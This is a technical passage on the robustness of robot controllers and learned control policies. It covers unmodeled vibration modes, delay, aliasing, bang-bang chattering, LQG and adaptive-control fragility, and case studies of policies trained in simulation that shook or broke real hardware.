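A designer who has only a rigid model can still guard against a mode it lacks, given a bound on how wrong the model is. Let P₀ be the model's response at each frequency and P₀(1 + Δ) the real machine's. The multiplicative error Δ is then the difference between the two as a fraction of the model's response. Suppose that its size is at most ℓ(f) at frequency f. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that a controller K that is stable with the model stays stable with the real machine if, at every frequency,

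|P₀K / (1 + P₀K)| < 1/ℓ(f)

and Δ is itself stable. The expression on the left, T for short, is the share of a target signal that the closed loop on the model reproduces. It is near 1 at the slow frequencies the controller is meant to track.

We can redraw the feedback system as a loop connecting the error Δ to the rest of the system, which reduces to T. If the magnitude of ΔT is below 1 at every frequency, a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop and dies out. If the model omits a 47 Hz mode and the error there is 50 times the model's response, T must be below 2% at 47 Hz.

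The same lecture notes apply this to a motor turning a flexible beam with a sensor at its tip. On the rigid model, the first controller looks excellent, moving the tip to a new position within about 0.3 seconds. The real beam has a bending mode at 0.84 Hz, where the rigid model is wrong by a factor of 15 and T is close to 1. Dahleh and colleagues report that the loop becomes unstable once they add this mode to the model.

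However, that outcome depends on the sign of the vibration mode. In the notes, the mode has a plus sign, so the bending moves the tip in the direction of the push, and the loop is stable. The loop becomes unstable with a minus sign, when the bending moves the tip the other way. The small-gain condition rejects the controller in both cases because it uses only the size of the error, not its phase. The condition is therefore safe but often stricter than a particular machine needs.

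Caution can also hurt performance. The replacement controller in the notes meets the condition by being a thousand times slower than the first design, and its step response takes minutes. Slowing the first design about fortyfold would have been enough, though even that would severely reduce performance.

### Gain stabilisation and phase stabilisation

Rocket engineers have the same problem, since a launch vehicle's bending affects both its sensors and the direction of its thrust. *Modelling, Simulation, and Control of a Flexible Space Launch Vehicle* (2023) names two general approaches. Gain stabilisation keeps the loop gain below 1 at the bending mode's frequency, so that the timing of the feedback doesn't matter. Phase stabilisation allows a gain above 1 but times the feedback to oppose the vibration.

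NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) gives the usual margins. A gain-stabilised mode should have a margin of 12 decibels, which means a loop gain of at most one quarter. With the example joint's amplification of 50, the policy, PD loop and motor together could feed back no more than 0.5% of a 47 Hz vibration as a push. For phase stabilisation, NASA recommends a margin of 45° and reserves the method for well-characterised low-frequency modes.

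At 47 Hz, a 45° phase margin corresponds to 2.7 ms of delay. A designer would have to know the loop's total delay at least that precisely, in a system that issues a command only every 20 ms. The mode's phase also changes by 90° across a band about 1 Hz wide, so a small change in the arm's pose could use up the margin. Engineers have achieved such timing in disk drives, whose resonances they know well. For a learned policy on an arm, gain stabilisation is more realistic than phase stabilisation.

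### Delay as lost phase

A delay of τ seconds adds 360° × f × τ of phase lag at frequency f. A typical 50 Hz policy has about 1.5 control intervals of delay, with one interval to compute and send the command and an average of half an interval from holding each command until the next. This 30 ms delay adds 11° of lag at 1 Hz, 54° at 5 Hz and 108° at 10 Hz. NASA's usual phase margin for a rocket's rigid motion is 30°, so a loop with that margin at 5 Hz would become unstable with 54° of unplanned lag.

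A simulator that applies one action for a whole control interval includes the hold's 10 ms of this delay in training. But if it computes each action instantly, it leaves out the other 20 ms, and the real loop has 36° less phase at 5 Hz than the one the policy trained in.

In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control*, Kourdis, Stępień and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of the delay. They trained a torque policy to move a small biped's foot in a circle while its body stayed fixed. When the policy made 200 decisions per second and the torque was held constant between them, the leg vibrated too much for the policy to be usable. They then computed the policy's Jacobian at each decision and had the motor boards apply it as feedback 40,000 times per second, and the leg became stable. The policy's local gain was the same in both cases, but the torque now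 followed the joint's motion between decisions. They call these experiments preliminary. They have not tried the method on walking, where impacts make the motion discontinuous, and they don't identify which part of the leg's dynamics was vibrating.

Bronars and colleagues reduced jitter by lowering the control rate. They trained new policies at several rates and counted a run as a jitter failure if the joint speeds were still fluctuating in its last two seconds. Failures fell from 21.8% of runs at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, even though the 10 Hz policy holds each command ten times as long and so loses more phase at any given frequency. They attribute this to the joints having time to settle before the next command, which gives the policy fewer unfamiliar readings to react to.

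The two results are compatible because very fast feedback acts before the motion has changed much, while very slow feedback acts after a well-damped motion has died out. Slow feedback therefore works only if there is enough damping. The example joint keeps 74% of its vibration after 100 ms, so a 10 Hz policy would still be reacting to it.

### The loop closed through an alias

A policy with a Nyquist frequency of 25 Hz can still take part in a 47 Hz feedback loop, because the hold and the sampling convert between 3 Hz and 47 Hz. A 3 Hz command leaves the hold with an image at 47 Hz, the mode amplifies that image, and sampling makes the resulting vibration appear at 3 Hz in the policy's input.

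An old formula gives the combined effect. At an apparent frequency f, the response that the samples show is

(1/T) Σ P(f + k f_s) H(f + k f_s)

summed over all whole numbers k, where f_s is the sampling rate, P is the machine's response and H is the hold's, which includes a factor of T. The samples thus add up the machine's responses at every frequency that folds onto f. Braslavsky, Meinsma and colleagues (1995), in *On a Key Sampling Formula Relating the Laplace and Z Transforms*, note that many textbooks use the formula without a rigorous proof, and they supply one along with the conditions it needs. Positions and velocities meet those conditions. An acceleration reading needs an extra term, because acceleration jumps at the same instant as the torque.

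For the example joint, again with the command as a direct push, the term at 3 Hz is about 1 and the term at 47 Hz is 3.2. They are a quarter of a cycle apart. With the smaller terms included, the sampled response at 3 Hz is 3.3 times as large as the slow bending alone would give, and lags it by 76°. A policy trained in a simulator without the mode was not trained on a system that responds this way.

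Suppose the policy responds to an apparent 3 Hz motion of amplitude 1 with a 3 Hz command of amplitude g. The hold's output also contains a 47 Hz component with 6.3% of the command's amplitude, and the mode amplifies that component 50 times, so the loop gain is 3.2g. The vibration can therefore grow if g exceeds about 0.3 and the phase is right.

The phase depends on what the policy reads. A policy that reads only angles and pushes back in proportion to them leaves the vibration stable at gains up to about 13 if it responds immediately. If it responds one control interval late, the vibration grows at gains above about 0.8.

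Velocity readings from a fast loop are much more dangerous. As the previous section described, they are about 16 times too large for the apparent sway and have the wrong sign. A policy that damps motion pushes against the measured velocity and holds each push for 20 ms. During that time, the joint swings through nearly a full cycle and finishes slightly behind where it started. On average, the joint therefore moves in the direction of the push, so the push adds energy. In this example, the vibration grows if the policy's damping push for a real 3 Hz sway of 1° is large enough to cause just 0.02° of static deflection.

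A soft PD loop raises that threshold because it weakens the 47 Hz image before the image reaches the structure. If the PD loop's natural frequency is 10 Hz, the policy would have to move its target by about 0.5° for each degree of real sway to reach the threshold, which is still an ordinary reaction for a balancing robot. At 1.6 Hz, it would have to move the target by about 18° per degree, so the feedback loop through the alias is no longer a practical concern.

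In the policy's own 50 Hz log, the unstable case looks like a 3 Hz sway that grows despite the damping. Training the policy to damp harder will make the sway grow faster.

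## Why optimised policies act at the control rate

Many trained policies send commands that jump back and forth at nearly every decision, although a 50 Hz policy could change its commands only slightly each time. Xu and Tran's pendulum policy, with its violent voltage swings, is an extreme case. Such commands can excite structural modes that the simulator leaves out.

There are three common explanations for this jitter. Rapid switching may earn reward in the simulator. It may have no effect on reward, so training never removes it. Or the policy may be so sensitive that small errors in its observations cause large changes in its commands. The remedy depends on the cause. Smoothing the commands lowers performance if the switching earns reward, but not if the switching has no effect. If sensor noise causes the jitter, a cleaner sensor may be enough.

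### Switching that earns reward

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace extreme commands to a classical result in optimal control. Suppose a machine's state s changes as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

where f is what the machine does by itself, g is the effect of the command, and the command a must stay between −1 and 1. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), the reward for the state minus the cost of effort. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

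p·g(s) a − c(a)

where p measures how much future reward a small change in each part of the state would bring.

If effort is not penalised, c is zero and this expression is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end. The best command is then +1 when p·g is positive and −1 when it is negative, which is called bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to the size of the command adds a third option, zero. With a penalty of a², the best command is half of p·g, limited to the range −1 to +1, and it usually varies smoothly.

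The lack of a penalty on effort therefore explains large commands, but large commands need not switch rapidly. The fastest way to move a rigid joint from one resting position to another is to push as hard as possible one way for half the time and the other way for the rest, which takes a single switch. Rapid switching starts when p·g stays near zero, as it can when the machine is where it should be. The formula then no longer determines the command, and a controller that uses only the extremes has to alternate between them to stay in place. In continuous time it may have to switch infinitely often, which control theorists call chattering. A 50 Hz policy can switch at most once every 20 ms, so its control rate sets how fast it chatters.

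For the example joint, the pattern of the chatter depends on the load. With no load, the command alternates at every decision and, as calculated earlier, the joint swings to about twice its static deflection. A steady load of 88% of the maximum push requires 16 forward pushes for every backward one. That pattern repeats every 340 ms, or 2.94 times per second, and its sixteenth harmonic is at 47.06 Hz, almost exactly the mode's frequency. The resulting vibration is about 0.7 times the deflection under a steady full push. A rigid simulator includes neither vibration, so optimising a policy in it does not penalise them.

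Seyde and colleagues tested how much trained policies use the extremes of their action range. They restricted four learning algorithms to choosing between the minimum and maximum action, then trained policies on simulated benchmark tasks such as running and walking. These policies generally performed as well as ordinary ones with a continuous choice of action. The ordinary policies also drifted to the limits, even though they could choose intermediate actions, especially when controlling a walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. On a cart-pole task that penalised effort, the policy used full commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it.

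Policies still seem to use mostly bang-bang control after training, when they no longer need to explore. Seyde and colleagues tested this by having new policies imitate finished ones. A student limited to the two extreme actions copied its teacher well on every task they tried except the humanoid.

The restricted policies were also about as robust as the ordinary ones to sensor noise, delays and lower control rates. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's dynamics act as a low-pass filter and smooth out the jumps. That is plausible for their simulated robots, but a lightly damped mode amplifies inputs near its natural frequency.

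### Switching that costs nothing

A simulated robot doesn't tire or wear out, so unless the reward penalises effort, doing nothing has no advantage over other actions. If a push to the right cancels a push to the left before the machine has moved far, the task reward hardly changes. An agent playing the video game Breakout can shake its paddle while the ball is far away and lose no points.

The loss of reward on a robot can also be tiny. If a rigid joint can accelerate at up to 100 radians per second squared and the policy reverses the full torque at every 20 ms control step, the joint moves by only 0.3° to either side. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* rewards joint accuracy with a term exp(−2e²), where e is the error. If e is in radians, this wobble lowers the term by at most 0.005%.

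Training noise easily hides such a small loss. The same paper's training method explores by adding an independent random offset, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (5.7°), to every joint target at every decision. Learning to avoid a 0.3° wobble amid that noise would take a lot of data.

Switching between actions can reflect or cause problems in learning even if it does not reduce the finished policy's reward. When two actions are equally good, a tiny error in the policy's estimate of their value can flip its choice, so jitter may be a sign of unreliable estimates. Jitter can also slow learning, because it is harder to work out which of many rapid, cancelling actions led to a later reward.

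The indifference explanation predicts that jitter will be worst where actions matter least, so a robot arm should shake more while waiting than while inserting a part. If it shakes more during the insertion, the explanation is probably wrong for that policy.

### Sensitivity to noise

*LipsNet++*, by Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), names two causes of fluctuating actions, noise in the observations and a policy that is not smooth, and treats them separately. Their effects multiply because the policy's Jacobian scales any observation error, so noise causes little fluctuation if either the sensors are accurate or the policy is insensitive to its inputs.

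Estimating velocity from successive encoder readings shifts the noise toward higher frequencies. If each 50 Hz reading has an independent error of 0.01°, the difference between successive readings gives a velocity error of about 0.7° per second. About 82% of this error's power lies between 12.5 and 25 Hz. A policy that reacts strongly to velocity turns this error into rapid jitter in its actions.

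Policies can become oversensitive because of the random offsets that training adds to their actions, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies*. The offsets change at every decision, so the search takes place at the control rate. Some of these rapid signals happen to earn high reward, and training fits the policy to them. This explanation overlaps with the first, because a jittery action may have earned its reward by chance in one run without being better on average.

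### Experiments that separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether the switching helps the task is to smooth the actions and measure how much of the original task reward is lost. A large loss suggests that it helps, while no loss suggests that it makes no difference to the reward. Filtering a trained policy's actions adds delay, which can itself lower the reward, so it is better to train a policy with a smoothness penalty and score it on the original task reward alone.

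Seyde and colleagues penalised both large actions and changes between successive actions for the walker and the four-legged robot. The actions became smaller and smoother. The four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward, which fits the idea that switching had increased its reward.

But a penalty can also prevent a policy from finding a good solution. In Seyde and colleagues' tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies penalised for effort learned to save effort and received no reward. Policies limited to extreme actions couldn't save effort, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks. A lower score after penalised training is therefore only weak evidence that the task requires switching. Adding the penalty gradually to a policy that already works would be a fairer test.

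*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies* trains a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human motions with a 30 Hz policy. The table gives the share of the commands' energy above 10 Hz when the policy is an ordinary neural network, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
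| Weak penalty on action changes (weight 0.1) | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Strong penalty on action changes (weight 1) | 1.5% | failed to learn | 0.5% |
| Penalty on the policy's Jacobian | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

At 30 decisions per second, the sequence of commands can only contain frequencies up to 15 Hz, so white noise would have a third of its energy above 10 Hz. Without smoothing, the backflip and footwork policies come close to that fraction.

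The strong penalty slowed learning but led to better imitation in walking and footwork, which suggests that rapid switching had been slightly hurting performance on those tasks. Training the backflip with the strong penalty failed, but the weaker penalty produced a working backflip with only 2.8% of the energy above 10 Hz. The strong penalty therefore probably failed because of how it affected learning, not because a backflip requires rapid commands.

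An engineer can test whether amplified noise causes the jitter by running the policy in simulation with exact readings and without the random offsets used in training. If the jitter disappears, noise was driving it. The humanoid results come close to this test. The policy takes the character's state from the simulator, and the offsets were evidently off, because the recorded walking commands change far less from step to step than the offsets alone would make them. The jitter remained, so it does not require sensor noise. The Jacobian penalty reduced it in all three tasks, which suggests that it arises from feedback through the character's own motion.

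These experiments support different explanations for different tasks, and oversensitivity has the best support in the imitation tasks. All the experiments used simulators, so they measure how switching affects simulated reward, not the damage it could do to a flexible machine.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Optimisation can produce a fragile controller even when its commands are smooth. Control theorists learned this in the 1970s from the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which a linear machine has random disturbances and noisy measurements, and the objective is quadratic in the state and the control effort. The optimal controller estimates the state from the measurements and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains.

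If the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal design has a guaranteed phase margin of 60°. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the optimal design has no guaranteed margins when the controller has to estimate the state.

Doyle proved this with an unstable machine that has only two state variables. Let q be the weight on errors relative to effort and σ the strength of the random disturbance. The optimal control and estimator gains are then proportional to

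f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now suppose that the real motor is m times as strong as the model assumes. Stability requires both

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q and σ both equal to 60, f and d are 10, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. With both equal to 1,000, the upper limit falls to 1.0009, and a motor 0.1% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. As the penalty on effort falls relative to the penalty on errors, q grows and the upper margin shrinks towards zero. The command has no limits here, so a smaller penalty on effort raises the gains instead of pushing the command to its limits, as having no penalty did in the bang-bang problem.

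In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) showed that learning from reward leads to the same fragility. They used a version of Doyle's machine sampled ten times per second, with q and σ set to 1,000. The policy had four adjustable numbers and no access to the machine's equations. The search started from 30,000 random settings and took 100 gradient ascent steps on expected reward from each. To save time, they computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from many simulated runs.

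The best policy had a cost only 8.3% above the optimum. It became unstable if the loop gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%, or if the phase shifted by 0.331°, which at 1 Hz is less than a millisecond of delay. The exact optimum was even more fragile. It became unstable if the gain rose by 0.07% or the phase shifted by 0.070°, so in this example a better optimiser would have produced a less robust controller.

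Adding more random disturbances during training does not reliably widen the margins, and on Doyle's machine it made them smaller. Random pushes come from outside the loop and leave its gain unchanged, so training on more of them does not expose the policy to a motor that is stronger or weaker than the model assumes.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the policy's command by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, redrawn each time they collected data. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, the margins grew and performance worsened. This amounts to domain randomisation of the motor's strength, and the designer can set b to choose how much performance to trade for robustness.

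Another test used a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped flexible mode at 10. The optimal controller could guarantee stability only for gain errors of up to about 0.9%, even though its model included the flexible mode. Over 25 training runs, learned policies tolerated gain errors of between 1.3% and 31%, with costs up to 18% above the optimum. Random gains improved the average margin here too.

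This only partly protects against a mode that is missing from the simulator. At b = 0.4, training covers commands up to 40% too strong or too weak, but at 47 Hz the rigid model of the example joint is wrong by a factor of 50.

### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while the machine runs, so it can start with safe gains and drift to dangerous ones. In the late 1970s and 1980, control theorists proved that several such controllers were stable if the model had the right structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could become unstable when the model omitted some of the machine's dynamics.

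Their designer believes that the machine is first-order, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1). The real machine is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor adds a pair of poles with a natural frequency of about 15 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.99. Unlike the example joint's mode, it has no resonant peak. It has almost no effect at low frequencies but adds phase lag at higher ones.

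The controller tries to make the output y follow a reference model, 3/(s + 3), driven by the command r. It applies u = k_y y + k_r r and adjusts the two gains according to

dk_y/dt = −y e and dk_r/dt = −r e

where e is the output minus the reference model's output. For the believed machine, the ideal gains are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start from −0.65 and 1.14, which are stable on the real machine.

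Rohrs and colleagues then applied the command

r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t

At 16.1 radians per second (2.6 Hz), the real machine's output lags the command by 180°, so it moves in the opposite direction. The oscillation at this frequency and the gains grew steadily until the loop went unstable, even though the gains were still well within the range that would have been stable if they had stopped changing.

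The growth comes from multiplying two oscillations of the same frequency. The product of sin ωt and sin(ωt + φ) is

½ cos φ − ½ cos(2ωt + φ)

The first term is constant, so the adjustment rule adds it up over time, while the second averages out. A steady oscillation in the error can therefore change a gain without limit. Rohrs and colleagues describe this part of the controller as having infinite gain. If the rest of the loop lags by 180° at the oscillation's frequency, the growing gain reinforces the oscillation that caused it.

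The simulation showed no instability with the command at 8 radians per second and a slightly larger amplitude of 2.0. The controlled machine's lag at that frequency was only 133°.

However, a disturbance at 8 radians per second caused instability when the command was constant. The output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation, but k_y drifted until the loop failed several hundred seconds later. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. Halving the disturbance that remains in the output quadruples the time to failure, so a short test can easily miss the instability.

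Rohrs and colleagues also rejected low-pass filtering as a remedy. They report that filtering the output leaves the basic stability problem unchanged, and that filtering the error only moves the destabilising command to a lower frequency. A filter adds lag, so the loop reaches 180° of phase lag at a lower frequency. Their objection concerns controllers that keep adapting, where the effect of even a weak remaining disturbance can accumulate, so it doesn't show that filters are useless for a policy with fixed weights.

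Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in a 1983 report that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the journal version (1985), they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and allowed for their use with safety nets, such as switching to a known stable controller.

### Åström's explanation and later remedies

In a commentary printed with the journal version, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that infinite gain was only part of the explanation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The gains can therefore drift along a curve of equally good values, and a disturbance can push them along it.

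For Rohrs's machine, that curve is the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y. Every stable pair (k_y, k_r) on it makes the output settle exactly at a constant command. The ideal pair (−1, 1.5) is on the line, but so is (−17, 17.5), where the real loop is on the verge of oscillating at 16.1 radians per second. In the assumed first-order model, both pairs are stable and have zero error at rest, so that error can't be used to distinguish them.

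As in the indifference explanation of jitter, the objective leaves some choices open, and the unmodeled dynamics make some of them dangerous. A policy can drift in this way on the robot only if it keeps learning there, because otherwise its weights stay fixed after training.

Åström summed up his approach as "don't fit a model to bad data." His remedy was a command that varies slowly enough for the simple model to hold and strongly enough to outweigh disturbances. If the command can't meet both conditions, the controller can add test signals or stop adapting.

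Others changed the adjustment rule. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) proposed a rule with a guaranteed range of starting conditions from which the signals converge despite unmodeled fast dynamics. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, stabilised Rohrs's own example by adding a term that pulls each gain back towards zero:

dk_y/dt = γ(y e − ν y² k_y)

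Here e has the opposite sign, γ is the speed of adaptation and ν is the strength of the pull. When adaptation is very fast, the controller approaches a fixed one with a feedback gain of 2/ν, so Nguyen could calculate its margins. The loop is stable when ν is above 0.117, which corresponds to the same limiting gain of about 17. At ν = 0.426, the phase margin is 45°. Nguyen notes that two older rules with similar damping also stabilise the example, but their settings must be found by trial and error.

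The tradeoff is that the output follows the command less accurately. According to Nguyen's formula, the output at ν = 0.426 settles at about 90% of a constant command. When the command oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the output reaches 7% of the command's amplitude, compared with 18% for the reference model.

In *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, Sumer and Bernstein (2012) applied a different adaptive method to a sampled version of the machine. Their controller stabilised it and eventually followed the sinusoidal command.

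Another approach is to limit the gains directly. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that with such limits all signals stay bounded for a class of unmodeled dynamics, whatever state the machine starts in. The proof assumes that the controller can measure every state variable in the design model. Allowing larger gains shrinks the class of unmodeled dynamics that the proof covers. Bounded signals can still oscillate, so the machine may keep shaking even where the proof applies.

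## Robots that failed after training in simulation

Several robots have shaken or broken after their policies worked well in simulation. The cause is hard to identify because a real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, including friction, backlash (play between gear teeth), delay, sensor noise, motor drive limits and structural vibration. Most of these can make a control loop oscillate.

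No one showed by measurement that the policy had excited a structural mode of the robot in any of the failures below, but some of the failures point to other fast dynamics that the simulator lacked.

### A broken wheel

Xu and Tran trained their swing-up policy on a noise-free model of the cart and pendulum with 0.01-second time steps. The policy chose a new voltage at every step, so its control rate was 100 Hz. It succeeded in simulation, and the swing-up also seemed to be working on the real cart until the wheel broke.

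The paper lists two violent voltage reversals, each within 20 ms. The voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts 0.67 seconds into the run, then went from 8.3 to −6.9 volts two-thirds of a second later. Based on the motor constants and masses in the paper, the first reversal changed the force on the cart by about 27 newtons, enough to change its acceleration by more than twice that of gravity. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and then the plastic wheel broke.

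The reward penalized the square of the voltage. But at the full 10 volts this penalty was only a tenth of the penalty for a hanging pendulum, so it did little to discourage extreme commands.

Xu and Tran suspect sensor noise, mismatch between the model and the cart, and a learning algorithm that ignored the motor's physical limits. Their best evidence is another simulation, in which they added random errors to the states and the voltage. The same policy then switched violently in the rigid model too, so the switching does not require a vibrating structure. Resonance also needs repeated pushes in step with the vibration, so two reversals 0.66 seconds apart are unlikely to build it up, although a single hard reversal can make a structure vibrate.

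The simplest explanation is that the policy overloaded a plastic part. The model included neither wheel slip nor breakage, so nothing in training discouraged them. Xu and Tran also trained a policy to balance the pendulum on the same cart, using the same time step and equations. It worked on the hardware even when someone tapped the pendulum about 14 degrees off vertical. This fits the explanation, since the model was evidently good enough for a policy that put less strain on the hardware.

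Xu and Tran's later swing-up policy also worked, but unlike the first, it had a filter on its commands and was trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%. Its success therefore doesn't show which change mattered.

### Hydraulics under a bang-bang policy

*Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues, 2023) tested learned policies on a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. The policies set the throttle, the steering angle and the positions of six hydraulic suspension arms.

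Policy A trained under ideal conditions. Policy B did too, but was penalized for changing its commands. Policies C1 and C2 had the same penalty and also trained with sensor noise and with delays like those of the real machine, which were 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the suspension.

In simulation all four policies drove smoothly and Policy A scored best, but its score dropped sharply on the real vehicle. Its throttle and steering commands jumped between extremes, and the team could hear the hydraulic motors straining rhythmically as they built up and released pressure. In three tests with a target 25 metres away, C2 reached it every time, C1 twice and B once. An error in the satellite positioning left only one usable run for Policy A.

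Wiberg and colleagues warn that bang-bang control can "excite higher-order dynamics", meaning behaviour too fast or too detailed for the model to capture. It is plausible that this happened here, because their simulator represented the drive as an engine connected to ideal differentials, with no hydraulic fluid whose pressure could build up or fall. The real machine's throttle also took at least 0.2 seconds to respond but received a new command every 0.125 seconds.

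The delays that Wiberg and colleagues modelled don't account for the drop. Policy A had trained without delays, but it still scored best when they added delays and noise to the simulation. The control rate also changed, from 10 Hz in training to 8 Hz on the vehicle, because the positioning system delivered only eight readings per second.

Aliasing is an unlikely cause. The other sensors produced 100 readings per second, and the software averaged all the readings since the last decision before passing them to the policy. This averaging would have weakened most fast vibrations in the policy's input.

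The suspension arms are probably not the cause either. In an earlier test, a prototype policy sent them bang-bang commands, and the simulated arms extended and contracted much as the real ones did. This leaves the drive and the steering as possible causes. The case is reasonable evidence that rapid switching disturbed an actuator whose dynamics the simulator lacked, but it comes from one run and from what people heard. A pressure recording from the wheel motors would have been much stronger evidence.

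### The Franka arm and its gains

The study of a Franka arm by Bronars and colleagues has far more data. To find out how the gains of the low-level controller affect a learned policy, they tried 49 combinations of stiffness k_p and damping k_d. The grid runs from a soft, lightly damped joint at one corner to a stiff, overdamped joint at the opposite corner. An overdamped joint returns to its target slowly and without overshoot.

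The researchers adjusted the simulator separately for each setting until it reproduced recorded motion of the real arm, a process called system identification. Otherwise, the simulator might have matched the arm at one setting and not at another, which would have made the comparison unfair. The arm moved all its joints along a sine wave of 0.1 radians (5.7°) for four seconds while the computer logged positions and velocities at 50 Hz. A search algorithm then adjusted six parameters for each joint: stiffness, damping, added inertia and three kinds of friction.

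For each setting, they trained policies in the matching simulator to move the arm to a target and ran them on the real arm without further training. They compared the real and simulated motion from matched starting positions, averaging the squared difference over 30 real runs per setting. The stiff, overdamped settings gave the best identification results, with an error less than a tenth of that elsewhere, but transferred worst.

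| Task | Mean error, stiff and overdamped | Mean error, other settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Reach joint angles, 10% randomisation | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Reach a hand position | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The main failure was the high-frequency oscillation described earlier, which randomisation did not remove. The average error was higher with randomisation in both groups of settings.

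The identification test partly explains this paradox. If the time in the paper's formula counts control steps, the sine wave's frequency was only 0.5 Hz. A stiff, well-damped joint follows such a slow target closely almost regardless of its friction or flexibility, so a simulator can easily match its motion. Bronars and colleagues give a similar explanation, that high damping suppresses effects such as joint flexibility. But this also means the test reveals little about those effects, and none of the six adjustable numbers could represent a flexible joint anyway.

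A run counted as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's velocity over the last two seconds exceeded 0.04 radians per second. This threshold clearly separates the runs that settled from those that kept oscillating, because the largest standard deviation among a run's joints had a median of 0.001 in the first group and 0.675 in the second.

Jitter failures fell from 21.8% at a control rate of 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20 Hz. The arm's own control loop, which was stable under smooth commands, ran at 1,000 Hz throughout.

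These results show that the jitter is repeatable, occurs only with the policy in the loop, and depends on the gains and the control rate, but they don't show what part of the real arm the simulator lacked. Bronars and colleagues hypothesize that stiff, overdamped controllers respond to small deviations with large torques, so when a policy reacts to noise or unmodeled dynamics, the controller pushes the arm further from anything seen in training. In support, they report that the policy's outputs differed most between simulation and reality at the settings where the motion also differed most. But any oscillation would increase both differences, whatever its cause.

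A vibrating joint or link is one candidate for the missing dynamics. There are at least two others.

One is the simulator's time step. The real control loop ran at 1,000 Hz but the simulated physics ran at only 100 Hz, a difference that Bronars and colleagues acknowledge as part of the gap. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*, work out what a coarse time step does to a PD loop. The simulated controller acts on a joint state that is slightly out of date, by a time δt that shrinks as the physics rate rises. For small δt, the simulated joint behaves as though it had a damping gain of

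k_d − δt k_p

and an inertia of

J − δt k_d

where J is the inertia entered into the simulator. Take a joint with an inertia of 1 kg m², k_d = 100 and δt = 5 ms. The simulated joint then behaves as if its inertia were 0.5 kg m². With k_d = 5, it would be 0.975. The error is thus largest in heavily damped settings, and high stiffness adds an error in the damping, so a coarse time step could cause trouble in the same corner of the grid without any structural mode.

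Sun and colleagues recommend changing the simulator's inertia and damping to compensate. The separate identification for each setting may have partly done this automatically. However, the identification could add no more than 0.5 to a joint's inertia, and it matched the arm only in slow motion. The formulas also hold only for motion that changes little within δt, so a match at 0.5 Hz doesn't guarantee one at 20 Hz. Because δt depends on how the simulator implements the loop, this explanation is hard to evaluate without knowing those details.

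The other possible cause is a safety limit in the real arm's software, which allows the torque on a joint to change by at most 990 newton metres per second. With a stiffness of 500 newton metres per radian, a sudden 3° change in the target requires about 26 newton metres, which takes 26 ms to build up. A 50 Hz policy would issue its next command after only 20 ms. The limit adds lag to large, fast corrections, and stiff settings are the most likely to reach it. Policies that violated the limit at a rate of up to 20% in simulation could still be selected, on the grounds that the real robot would enforce it.

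According to Aljalbout and colleagues, commercial motor drives often contain hidden filters against aliasing and resonance, as well as limits on the rate of change, and general-purpose simulators leave these out. Often only the manufacturer knows the details of such limits. A filter meant to suppress one vibration can also add lag that starts another.

The frequency of the jitter would help choose between the candidates, but the study reports only its size. For a steady oscillation, a velocity of 0.675 radians per second means a swing of about 0.9° to each side at 10 Hz, or 0.2° at 47 Hz. If the computer logged these runs at 50 Hz, as it did for the identification, a 47 Hz vibration would look the same as a 3 Hz one in the log. The jitter count would still be valid, because aliasing preserves a vibration's size.

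Repeating the training with 1,000 Hz physics would test the time-step explanation, and adding the torque limit to the simulator would test the other. If the jitter persisted after both changes, a structural or transmission mode would become a much more likely cause.

### Shaking that grows with the control rate

Two other teams have found that real robots oscillate more when the policy runs faster.

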